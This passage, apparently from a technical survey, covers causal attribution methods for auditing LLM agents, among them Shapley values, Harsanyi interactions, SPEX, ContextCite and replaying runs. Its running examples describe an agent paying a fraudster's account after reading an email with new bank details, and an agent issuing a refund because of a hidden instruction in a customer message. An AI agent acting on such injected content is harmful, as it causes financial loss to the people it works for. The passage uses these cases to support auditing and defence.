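Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is used for. If a company wants to predict the effect of deleting a passage, the score should fall once the model can answer without it. But a low score would be a poor reason to discard a document if the company wants to know which documents justify the answer. Some of the change may also come from the training in general, not from the particular facts the model learned.

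### When is a duplicate a cause?

Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, which they call *overdetermination* when several causes are each enough for an outcome, and *pre-emption* when one of them acts and thereby prevents another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats these as the two basic patterns that a theory of causation in particular cases must handle. Both are awkward for theories based on what would have happened without the cause, as Andreas and Günther (2022) explain for overdetermination.

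The usual legal test of causation is whether the outcome would have occurred *but for* the alleged cause. A leave-one-out effect applies this test to a source. The test fails when there are two copies, because removing one leaves the other to produce the same outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2001 definition solves this by allowing other facts to change, within limits. If copy B is removed, the payment depends on copy A, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B.

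*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a stricter definition, which lets an investigator hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Since B was present in the real run, removing A alone changes nothing, so A is not a cause by itself. The two copies together are the cause, and each is part of it. The earlier definition matches the two Harsanyi interactions of 1, while the stricter one matches the effect of deleting both copies. Halpern argues that a good definition should be useful, but doesn't claim to have proved that any definition is the right one.

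Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the earlier definition into a number. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on this one. For either copy of the email, k is 1, because the other copy has to go first, so the degree is 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote decides the result, so each vote for the winner has a degree of 1/6.

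| Case | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two copies, either enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Five copies, any one enough | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Eleven votes in favour, six needed | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

The degree of responsibility distinguishes the top two rows, which have the same Shapley values, and does not drop to zero for copies. But the degrees aren't shares of a total. Du and Chen (2026) stress this in *Audita*, where they apply the measure to the commands of automated systems. The measure also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so an investigator must first decide how large a fall in probability counts as stopping the payment.

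The measure fits people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did. However, it doesn't measure moral responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

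A model must include more information to handle pre-emption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes, with a degree of 1/2 each. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's throw gets 1 and Billy's gets 0. Suzy's degree drops back to 1/2 if cases in which Billy throws and misses are excluded because the story assumes that his aim is perfect.

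### Which copy did the agent read?

Like the simpler model of the rocks, ablation scores record which sources were present and whether the agent made the call, but not what happened in between. Imagine one agent that reads only the first available copy of an email, another that reads only the last, and a third that reads them all. All three make the payment if at least one copy is present, and none does otherwise. Every subset of sources has the same score for all three agents, so any index computed from these scores gives the copies the same credit in each case. Yuan and colleagues likewise note that covering one or both copies of a document can't reveal which copy the model used.

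An investigator could change the account number in one copy and see which number the agent uses. But the copies would then disagree, and an agent that accepted the first number it saw in the real run might compare the two more carefully in the test. The test therefore shows which copy the agent uses when the copies conflict, which may not be the one it used in the real run, when they agreed.

To learn more, an investigator needs evidence from inside the model. One test, based on Halpern's stricter definition, is to hold copy B's internal contribution at its value in the real run and then remove copy A. Only blocking the model's access to A is less informative, because the model may then use B instead, just as it would if A were deleted. If the payment stops when B's contribution is held fixed, A caused the payment. If the payment continues, and also continues when the copies swap roles, each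 copy's contribution in the real run was enough on its own to produce it. The test requires an open model and a way to isolate each copy's contribution, which is difficult because a model may use the first copy while it processes the second.

Internal evidence can also help show whether an answer came from the context or from training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When the model knew a fact and the context was irrelevant, the probes attributed 92% of answers to training, which is a useful check because the irrelevant text couldn't have supplied those answers. When the context and training could both supply the answer, the probes attributed 87.1% to the context, but this result can't be checked in the same way because nobody knows which source the model really used. Probes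 of this kind also don't identify which of several emails in the context an answer came from.

To prevent another payment, the company has to deal with both copies, so it may not matter which one the agent read. It matters more when only one source was authorized to set the account. If a verified directory update and a stranger's email both gave the new number, ablation could show that the agent would have made the same payment from the update alone, but not that it had followed the update rather than the email.

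## Estimating interactions from a limited number of runs

The invoice example has only eight subsets, but the number doubles with each added source. Eight sources have 256 subsets, 16 have 65,536, and 64 have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Ignoring interactions among more than three sources greatly reduces the number of subsets needed, because a Harsanyi interaction of three sources depends only on the subsets of those three. With this limit, Liao and colleagues count 697 subsets for 16 sources and 43,745 for 64.

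None of those 697 subsets contains more than three sources, so the real prompt isn't among them. An investigator can instead start from the full prompt and score the subsets that leave out at most three sources, which takes the same number of runs. This shortcut doesn't work for the Shapley and Banzhaf indices, because they average over backgrounds of every size.

With fewer scores, an estimate can be wrong for three reasons:

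- Output noise: the agent doesn't always do the same thing with the same prompt. More runs of each subset reduce this error.
- Sampling error: the investigator scores only some of the subsets. Scoring more of them reduces this error.
- Bias: the method assumes that only small combinations matter, or only a few. If that is false, more data won't correct the estimate.

### How noise grows with the size of an interaction

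Suppose an investigator estimates each score by counting calls in n fresh runs. If the true probability of the call is p, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A Harsanyi interaction of k sources adds and subtracts 2^k of these scores. The variances of independent estimates add up whatever the signs, so if p is similar for all the subsets,

Var[I(S)] = 2^k · p(1 − p) / n.

The noise is greatest when the call is a coin flip, with p = 0.5. Here is what it then takes to get a standard error of 0.05, which means a 95% interval of about ±0.10:

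| Harsanyi term | Subsets | Runs per subset | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Pair | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Triple | 8 | 800 | 6,400 |

Each additional source doubles both the number of subsets and the runs each subset needs, so the total number of runs quadruples. Calls that are nearly certain or nearly impossible need fewer runs. At a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the totals are 36% of those in the table.

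In the invoice case, the interaction of the email and the note is 0.70, and the interaction of all three sources is 0. With 20 runs per row, the standard errors of these estimates would be 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. The investigator could be confident that the email and the note interact, but could not rule out a three-way interaction of 0.2 or 0.3.

Indices that average over many backgrounds are much less noisy. The next table gives standard errors for eight sources when an investigator runs each of the 256 subsets ten times and the agent has a 50% chance of taking the action on every call.

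| Index | Single source | Pair | All eight sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| Shapley | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Fourier | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This is one reason why Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients. They report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for Harsanyi interactions directly, failed in practice because it amplified the noise. But the Fourier coefficients, which have smaller errors, measure different quantities. An average over 128 backgrounds, most of which lack several sources, can be precise without measuring the effect of deleting the note from the real prompt. The estimate of that effect still has a standard error of 0.22 here, because it depends on only two of the 256 subsets.

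Fixed-output scoring uses the log-probability or log-odds of the recorded call, so it avoids output noise. Liao and colleagues used it to score all 256 subsets for 1,350 targets in each of four models, a total of 1.4 million scores. Estimating the same scores from 20 runs each would have taken about 28 million runs.

Fixed-output scores have a drawback when agents reason before they act, as many do. The probability that such an agent makes a call is an average over all the reasoning it might write, but a fixed-output score uses one recorded piece of reasoning or none. If deleting the note would mainly change how the agent reasons about the invoice, the score may hardly change. The score also doesn't show what the agent would do instead. A sensible compromise is to search for influential sources with fixed-output scores and then confirm the few that matter with fresh runs.

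### Repeated runs at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even at a *temperature* of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

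The 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. A short tool call with no reasoning before it might therefore have been the same every time, but when an agent reasons for thousands of tokens, its runs have many more chances to diverge. The researchers made all 1,000 texts identical throughout by rewriting the operations so that batch size no longer affected the results. Someone who investigates an agent through a commercial service usually can't make this change.

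One run per subset at temperature zero is therefore not an exact measurement. It also measures different behavior if the agent normally runs at a higher temperature, because an agent that usually pays 80% of the time may pay every time at temperature zero. Rounding affects fixed-output scores too. The differences are usually small, but an interaction of eight sources combines 256 scores, so if their errors are independent, the interaction's typical error is 16 times that of a single score.

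Server load can also bias a comparison. If all the runs with the note happen during the day and all the runs without it happen at night, a difference in load could look like an effect of the note. Running the subsets in random order prevents this, and using the same random numbers with and without a source can cancel some of the remaining noise.

### False findings among many interactions

Eight sources have 92 possible terms, counting single sources, pairs and triples, and 16 sources have 696. If every true effect were zero and an investigator reported each term whose 95% interval excluded zero, they would report about five terms by chance with eight sources and 35 with 16. Among 92 independent estimates with a standard error of 0.10, the largest in magnitude would typically be about 0.27, which could look impressive.

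False findings are also likely to appear as complex interactions. With equal numbers of runs per subset, a triple has twice the standard error of a single effect, and 56 of the 92 terms are triples. Ranking the terms by size will therefore tend to put noisy triples near the top, and triples are where an analyst may hope to find effects that simpler methods miss.

The terms are not independent either, because they share scores. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, an agent has to choose the right order number from a context that also contains a neighbouring order and a failed exchange. The three strongest interactions are −49.2, −49.0 and +48.9 log-odds, and all involve the same three records. They shouldn't count as separate discoveries, and an error in one shared score could have distorted all three.

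A *permutation null* shows how large a result chance alone would produce. Liao and colleagues shuffled the labels "valid", "neutral" and "invalid" among each target's sources 500 times and recalculated the share of interaction strength that involved unauthorised sources. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, and applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are several tests. The real share was significantly higher than the shuffled one in 11 of the 12.

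A null rules out only the explanation it simulates. On average, the real share exceeded the shuffled one by 5.8 percentage points. Shuffling labels only among sources with similar content, such as identifiers or instructions, reduced the excess to 4.0 points. Comparing unauthorised sources with other sources that competed for the same decision reversed the difference to −1.8 points. Much of the original excess may therefore reflect competition between sources rather than a lack of permission.

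Shuffling labels also leaves the scores unchanged, so it can't show whether a particular interaction is just noise. To test this, an investigator can fit the scores with single-source effects only, shuffle the remaining errors among the subsets, recalculate every interaction, and repeat the shuffle several hundred times. A real interaction should be larger than the largest one in 95% of the shuffles. Using the largest interaction from each shuffle accounts for the search across many interactions, but the test assumes that the errors are of similar size in all subsets.

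The simplest protection is to use half the runs to choose the largest interaction and the other half to estimate it. If the 0.27 was noise, the second estimate will usually be much closer to zero. An interval calculated from the runs used to choose the interaction doesn't provide this protection.

Intervals also have to account for dependence between observations. Liao and colleagues resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's three targets and four model evaluations together, because all twelve combinations depend on the same text. For a single payment, an investigator would resample the runs within each subset. The resulting interval would describe uncertainty about that payment, not about how the agent handles invoices in general.

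### Sampling orders for Shapley values

The usual way to estimate Shapley values is **permutation sampling**, which averages each source's effect over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. The estimates are unbiased. With 16 sources, each order takes 15 new scores, because all orders share the empty and full prompts.

The estimated shares always add up to the full score minus the empty one, even after a single order, so a correct total doesn't mean they are accurate. In the invoice example, the email's contribution ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Sixteen random orders, the number MeClear uses for memories, would leave a standard error of 0.08 even without output noise.

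In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared sampled Shapley values with exact ones. They simulated economies and financial markets with four agents acting over five steps, and measured how much each of the 20 actions contributed to events such as a market crash. The exact values depend on about a million subsets of these actions. The table shows the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact values, where 1 means that both sets of values are in the same proportions. The ranges cover averages for five models in two simulations.

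| Samples | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66–0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95–1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 |

A thousand samples take roughly 20,000 scores, or 2% of the total. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values. If an estimate for the invoice were perfect except that it gave the directory record +0.05 instead of −0.05, the similarity would still be 0.99, even though someone reading the report would wrongly conclude that the record encouraged the payment.

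Choosing subsets adaptively can save runs. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each step in an agent's written instructions. The method first scores the empty set, the full set, each step alone, and each set with one step missing. It then favours subsets that differ by one step from several already scored, so that each new score yields several comparisons, and it concentrates on comparisons that still vary a lot. Because earlier results influence which subsets are scored next, the comparisons being averaged no longer come from random subsets. The researchers therefore call the result a biased approximation, intended for ranking the steps rather than measuring their values precisely.

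### Fitting a simple model to random subsets

Another approach is to score some random subsets and fit a simple formula that predicts the rest. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, includes each source with probability one half, calculates the log-odds of the recorded answer, and fits

predicted score = b + Σ w_j · x_j,

where x_j is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight w_j is the source's credit. The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. This technique, called *LASSO*, sets many weights to exactly zero.

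The penalty is why 32 subsets were enough for the 98 sources in the Antarctica example. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but LASSO can often find the few that matter if most are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and question answering. Even in long contexts, usually only a handful of sources changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. LASSO also predicted held-out subsets better than ordinary regression when there were few observations.

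If the score comes from counting calls, running many different subsets once each is better than running a few subsets many times. Every run helps estimate all the weights, and a new subset reduces the sampling error as well as the output noise.

ContextCite has no terms for interactions. Fitting single-source weights to all eight invoice probabilities, without a penalty, gives the email 0.50, the note 0.35 and the directory record −0.05. These weights happen to equal the Shapley values, but they don't show that the note works only with the email. More subsets wouldn't help, because the error comes from the missing interaction terms.

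**SPEX**, Kang and colleagues' method, does look for interactions. With 64 sources there are 8.3 million combinations of at most five, too many to include in a regression. SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and chooses the subsets so that those few can be identified:

1. It connects each source at random to some of eight on-off switches. A source is present or absent depending on whether an odd or even number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, which give 256 subsets to score.
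2. It applies a Fourier transform to the 256 scores. This gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many combinations. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one large coefficient.
3. It scores the subsets again with certain sources flipped, so that present becomes absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the flipped sources. For example, flipping only the email reverses the sign of the coefficient for the email and the note, while flipping both leaves it unchanged.
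4. It chooses the flips using an error-correcting code from digital communications, so that the pattern of signs identifies the combination even if noise has reversed some of them.
5. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the totals that contain it, which may expose another one. It does this with three independent sets of switches until it finds no more.

In the standard setting, this takes 21,504 scores for 12 to 36 sources and 27,648 for 37 to 92. The number rises slowly, to 43,008 for almost 2,000 sources, but it is large even when there are few sources. With up to 14 sources, scoring every subset takes fewer scores. A smaller setting uses a sixteenth as many scores but gives less accurate results.

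Kang and colleagues tested the fitted models on 10,000 new random subsets for each input. The table shows how much of the variation in the score each method explained (R²) when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from Wikipedia sentences.

| Sentences | Best single-source fit | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
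| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when the alternatives become too slow. For 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with triples scored 0.72, higher than SPEX.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer scores. Its authors noticed that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs. In two tasks, they took the combinations with the strongest Fourier coefficients and dropped one input from each. The smaller combination was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one input at a time.

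ProxySPEX scores random subsets of the inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest; about 200 were enough in the two tasks. It can also refit those coefficients to the original scores. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n subsets for n inputs. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many scores, and its predictions were roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear fit's.

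| Method | Scores for 16 sources | Scores for 64 sources |
|---|---|---|
| All leave-one-out effects | 17 | 65 |
| 100 random orders | 1,502 | 6,302 |
| All subsets of up to three sources | 697 | 43,745 |
| SPEX, standard setting | 21,504 | 27,648 |
| ProxySPEX | 128–512 | 768–3,072 |

The trees did poorly on an artificial function in which groups of five inputs mattered but no smaller groups did. This may be less of a problem for agents. The agent that needs three documents has only one Harsanyi interaction, the triple, but its Fourier coefficients are all the same size, so the smaller combinations that the trees rely on also have nonzero coefficients.

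In practice, random subsets rarely contain every source a complicated call needs. If a call needs five particular sources, only one random subset in 32 includes them all. With 16 sources and the smallest ProxySPEX budget, the trees' training data would include about four runs in which the call succeeds.

### Good predictions in the wrong place

A fitted model can have a high R² on random subsets and still be inaccurate near the real prompt. When each of 16 sources is present with probability one half, a typical subset is missing about eight of them. Only 17 of the 65,536 subsets are missing one source or none, so a test on 10,000 random subsets would include two or three of these. The model could be badly wrong about every leave-one-out effect with almost no change in its R².

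The single-source fit to the invoice has an R² of 0.75, but it predicts a score of 0.65 for the real prompt, whose true score is 0.80. It also predicts that deleting the note would lower the score by 0.35, when the true drop is 0.70.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The first checks how well the weights rank the effects of random ablations. The second deletes the highest-scoring sources from the full context and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The second test is more informative about the real prompt, but only for the highest-scoring sources.

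An investigator can test a fitted model directly on the real prompt and on prompts that lack one or two sources. With 16 sources, this takes 137 scores. If the model does badly, refitting it on new subsets that keep most of the sources will improve its accuracy near the full prompt, but its weights will then describe effects there rather than an average over all subsets.

### How few calls can leave-one-out effects take?

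Computing every leave-one-out effect directly takes one score per source, plus one for the full prompt. This is cheap for 16 records but expensive for a prompt of 100,000 tokens if each token is a source. It is sometimes possible to do better. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that, for a suitably *stable* model, an algorithm can estimate the scores after all n single deletions to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of

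√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations, or n if that is smaller. The number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The method assigns each token a continuous value, from fully present to fully switched off, and treats the score as a smooth function of these values. It changes many values at once in random directions and measures how the score's gradient changes, so each evaluation gives information about every token. Where this estimate looks unreliable for a token, the method deletes that token directly instead. Stability means that the function's higher-order terms, which include the interactions, shrink quickly enough around the real prompt.

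This requires access to the model's gradients, which rules out closed models. There is also no standard way to switch a token partly off. Liaw and colleagues gradually reduce the model's attention to the token, but not every method would satisfy the stability condition. Their tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with the condition, but an agent whose choice flips abruptly between two accounts might violate it. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 215 evaluations multiplied by an unspecified constant, so for a few dozen records it is simpler to delete each one.

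### Screening out sources first

When there are too many sources for a full analysis, an investigator can discard those that seem unimportant and analyse the rest. Liao and colleagues tested this by adding unrelated material from archived tasks to their eight-source prompts, for a total of 12 or 16 sources. They then selected eight sources and compared the results with an analysis of all subsets of up to three sources.

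Single-source screening ranks the sources by their individual effects. Pairwise screening also scores every pair and accounts for the strongest pair effects. The results below come from 450 combinations of target and model for each prompt size.

| Sources | Screening | Subsets scored | Unauthorised competitors kept | Rank correlation with full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Single | 97 of 299 | 81.6% | 0.77 |
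| 12 | Pairwise | 135 of 299 | 92.0% | 0.94 |
| 16 | Single | 101 of 697 | 78.6% | 0.66 |
| 16 | Pairwise | 193 of 697 | 87.8% | 0.88 |

Choosing eight sources at random would keep 67% of the competitors when there are 12 sources and 50% when there are 16. Pairwise screening does much better, but with 16 sources it still loses about one in eight of the sources that matter most to an audit. Real prompts may be harder to screen, because the added material in this test was clearly marked as belonging to other tasks.

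In the invoice example, the note alone has no effect on the payment, so screening sources one at a time could discard it. Screening pairs would reveal its effect in combination with the email. But pairwise screening from the empty prompt would miss the interaction in the agent that needs three documents, since no single document or pair changes that agent's action.

Adding the leave-one-out effects solves that problem, because deleting any of the three documents from the full prompt stops the call. With 16 sources, this takes only 17 more scores. But leave-one-out effects can't replace the pairs. If the prompt contained two copies of the note, neither would do anything alone and deleting either would change nothing, so only pairing each copy with the email would reveal its effect.

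## Sources that act through earlier steps of the run

An analysis of the final prompt can miss a source that influenced the action through an earlier step of the run. Suppose the agent reads in an email that a supplier's new bank details are on the supplier's web portal. The agent searches the portal, finds a page with an account number, and pays into that account. By the time it makes the payment, the prompt already contains the page with the number, so the email has little further effect on the payment.

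Suppose the agent makes this payment 90% of the time given the full final prompt, and 85% of the time if an investigator deletes the email from that prompt but leaves the page. If the email had never arrived, the agent would have searched the portal in only 10% of runs. It never pays into the new account without the page, so the probability of the payment would then be 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085.

| What the investigator does | Probability of the payment | Effect of the email |
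|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.90 | – |
| Deletes the email from the final prompt | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Deletes the email when it arrives and lets the agent continue | 0.085 | 0.815 |

The email's *total effect* is 0.815. Its *direct effect*, which doesn't depend on the search, is 0.05. The other 0.765 is its *mediated effect*, which comes from changing what the agent did in between. No index calculated from the final prompt can recover the mediated effect, because the search has already happened in every version of that prompt.

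### Frozen histories

An investigator can edit one item of the transcript and leave everything after it as recorded (a *frozen history*), or have the agent redo every later step (a *replay from the point of change*). To measure the direct effect of an earlier step, the investigator changes that step, holds the later steps at their recorded actions, and observes the outcome. This is the same as editing a frozen history if the outcome is the final call and the change only deletes text from that call's prompt. The two methods differ when the earlier step also did something in the world, such as cancelling an order.

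Researchers disagree about how much to rerun. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history behind later decisions, so a test that doesn't regenerate those decisions may miss the wider consequences. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that full reruns are costly and hard to interpret, since later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. It describes a method that samples a single decision several times with and without the change. This suits a developer improving one decision, but it can't show how the email affected the whole run.

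Some methods mix the two. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and replays the user's recorded messages, although the user might have responded differently to the new reply.

A frozen history can also contain copies of the deleted material. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a plan for simulated household tasks. They compared the model's internal activity with and without the plan in its transcript. The difference (0 means none) was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second.

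By the second action, the transcript without the plan included reasoning that the agent had written while it could see the plan. This reasoning may repeat parts of the plan, so the decline in the measured difference doesn't show that the plan soon stopped mattering. Stripping the reasoning from only one transcript would make the two transcripts differ in another way. In an exploratory test on a Qwen3 model, the measured difference grew over time, so the decline isn't universal.

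The method that Qian and colleagues use for the late-delivery refund also relies on a frozen transcript. It credits each item with its *temporal gain*, the change in the action's log-probability when the item is first revealed. In one of their cases, a user reports a rainstorm, and the agent updates its memory to show a high risk and moves a parcel delivery to the garage. The agent's memory update gets the most credit, although the user's report prompted it. In another, a fitness coach recommends gentle exercises, and its earlier reply about the user's knee injury gets the most credit, rather than the user's message reporting it.

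These results may correctly identify the text that the last action relied on most. They don't show what would have happened without the user's report, because the agent's later notes about it stay in the transcript. The timing can also lower the report's credit, because the agent would normally update its memory immediately after the report. Moving the parcel may therefore be an unlikely *next* action even if the report makes it almost inevitable later.

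Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have influenced the action. In 94% of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. This measures agreement with human readers about sentences within a step. Qian and colleagues give only case descriptions as evidence that the method found the right step.

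### Rerunning the agent from a chosen step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software that changes one step of a run and lets the agent continue from there. It offers five interventions:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool result
- edit the context
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

The agent then runs forward several times, which gives a distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals. Editing the context would remove the supplier's email, but Shah's attributions mostly rely on *resampling*, or drawing the action again, which shows how much the outcome still depended on the agent's choice at that step.

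Resampling one step also resamples every step after it. An early step that did nothing can therefore seem influential, because the rerun may change a later step that was decisive. Shah deals with this by using the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which resampling could still have prevented the failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The rule selects the decision rather than the tool call that carried it out.

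Steps can interact just as sources can, so Shah also estimates Shapley values for steps, using random orders of the steps as in permutation sampling. Here v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent resamples the rest.

To test this, Shah built an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91.

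The true total is 1 − q², where q is the chance that a resampled step goes wrong, so q is 0.3. If the two steps are independent, failure has probability 1 when both keep their recorded actions, 0.3 when one does and 0.09 when neither does. Each step's exact Shapley value is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455, close to the estimates. Single-step resampling would give 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later step is resampled too, and 0.70 for the later one. These sum to 1.61, compared with a true total of 0.91, so they count much of the effect twice.

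The test shows that the estimator works when the steps are simple random draws and the correct answer is known, but not how well it works on a real agent with dozens of steps. Shah's demonstrations also use mocked tools, which return prepared results and have no side effects. For the invoice, an investigator would need a copy of the payment system, because rerunning the agent on the real one could pay the fraudster again.

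### A four-step chain with known effects

Mahale uses another artificial run to show how much the treatment of later steps matters. Each of four steps chooses 0 or 1. The first and third are idle and influence nothing. The second, a retrieval, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth, the execution, copies the retrieval 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the execution. In the recorded run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

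Mahale resamples one step at a time and compares the average outcome with the recorded one. For the total effect, later steps run again with either fresh random numbers or those of the recorded run (*common random numbers*). For the direct effect, later steps keep their recorded actions. The mediated effect is the total effect under common random numbers minus the direct effect.

| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, shared randomness | Direct | Mediated |
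|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3. Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

**With fresh randomness**, resampling the first step also resamples the retrieval and the execution. The average outcome falls to 0.50, the same value that resampling the retrieval itself gives. The idle third step also gets the same effect as the execution. Mahale proves that both matches hold on every run of this chain, so more reruns or a stricter threshold can't distinguish the idle step from the decisive one.

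**With shared randomness**, resampling an idle step changes nothing else, so its effect is exactly zero. When the retrieval is resampled, the outcome is still 1 if the retrieval stays at 1, and 0 if it changes to 0, because the execution copies it. The average outcome is 0.50, which gives an effect of −0.50. For the direct effect, the execution stays at 1 even when the retrieval changes to 0, so the outcome is then 0.50. The average outcome is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25.

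Shared randomness also has a flaw. In about one run in ten, the execution does the opposite of the retrieval. Reusing the same random number preserves this reversal, so a retrieval of 1 leads to an execution of 0 and vice versa, and the outcome is 0.50 either way. The decisive retrieval then gets an effect of exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. The two paths cancel exactly because they have equal weight. This never occurred with the five other weights Mahale tried, but effects that nearly cancel could still mislead. An auditor who sees a zero in a single run therefore can't conclude that the step did nothing.

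The direct effect has a different weakness. When the retrieval changes to 0 but the execution stays at 1, the run contains a combination that this agent would produce only one time in ten. The final prompt in the portal example has the same problem if removing the email leaves nothing to explain why the agent searched the portal.

The chain also explains why the two rules for locating a cause disagreed on 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule selected the execution every time, while the other rule, which selects the step with the largest effect under shared randomness, usually selected the retrieval. The eight agreements aren't reassuring, because they appear to be the runs in which the retrieval's effect cancelled to zero. A company deciding where to put a final check would need to know about the execution, while one tracing the source of the wrong information would need to know about the retrieval.

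The result of Shah's rule also depends on the number of reruns. In the recorded run above, the execution's effect of −0.05 comes from an outcome that changes one time in ten. With 20 reruns, the effect's interval would usually include zero, and the rule would then usually select the retrieval. With 100 reruns, the rule would almost always select the execution.

### Sharing randomness when the prompts differ

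Common random numbers are harder to use with a language model, which uses a random number to choose each token. If two prompts produce slightly different probabilities, the same number can select different tokens, and the texts then diverge.

Mahale measured this on two sets of simulated probabilities, where 18% of the probability would have to move to make them equal. The best way of pairing the draws chose the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the random number did so between 63% and 0.4% of the time, depending largely on vocabulary size. Even at 82% per token, twenty tokens in a row would match only about 2% of the time. Nobody has checked these figures on a real model, and an irrelevant edit may change the probabilities by much less than 18%. Reusing random numbers also requires a record of them and a server that gives the same probabilities each time, which commercial services often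 don't provide.

Matching random seeds may still remove some noise from a comparison. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how much tool output an agent should keep, restores the agent to a saved state and compares three pairs of runs with matching seeds.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a third rule, under which a step keeps its recorded result if its inputs are unchanged and is resampled if they have changed. On Mahale's chain, this rule gives idle steps exactly zero. It gives the retrieval −0.475 in the recorded run, and an effect of magnitude 0.225 in the runs where shared randomness gives zero.

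The rule avoids the false zero because the execution gets a new random number whenever the retrieval changes. But Li and colleagues tested it in small reinforcement-learning tasks, where it is clear whether a step's inputs have changed. In a language-model agent, any edit to the context changes the input to every later step that can read it, so the agent would have to resample all those steps, which would give the same result as fresh randomness. The rule is more useful for tools, because a look-up with the same arguments can return its recorded result.

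### Several paths from the same source

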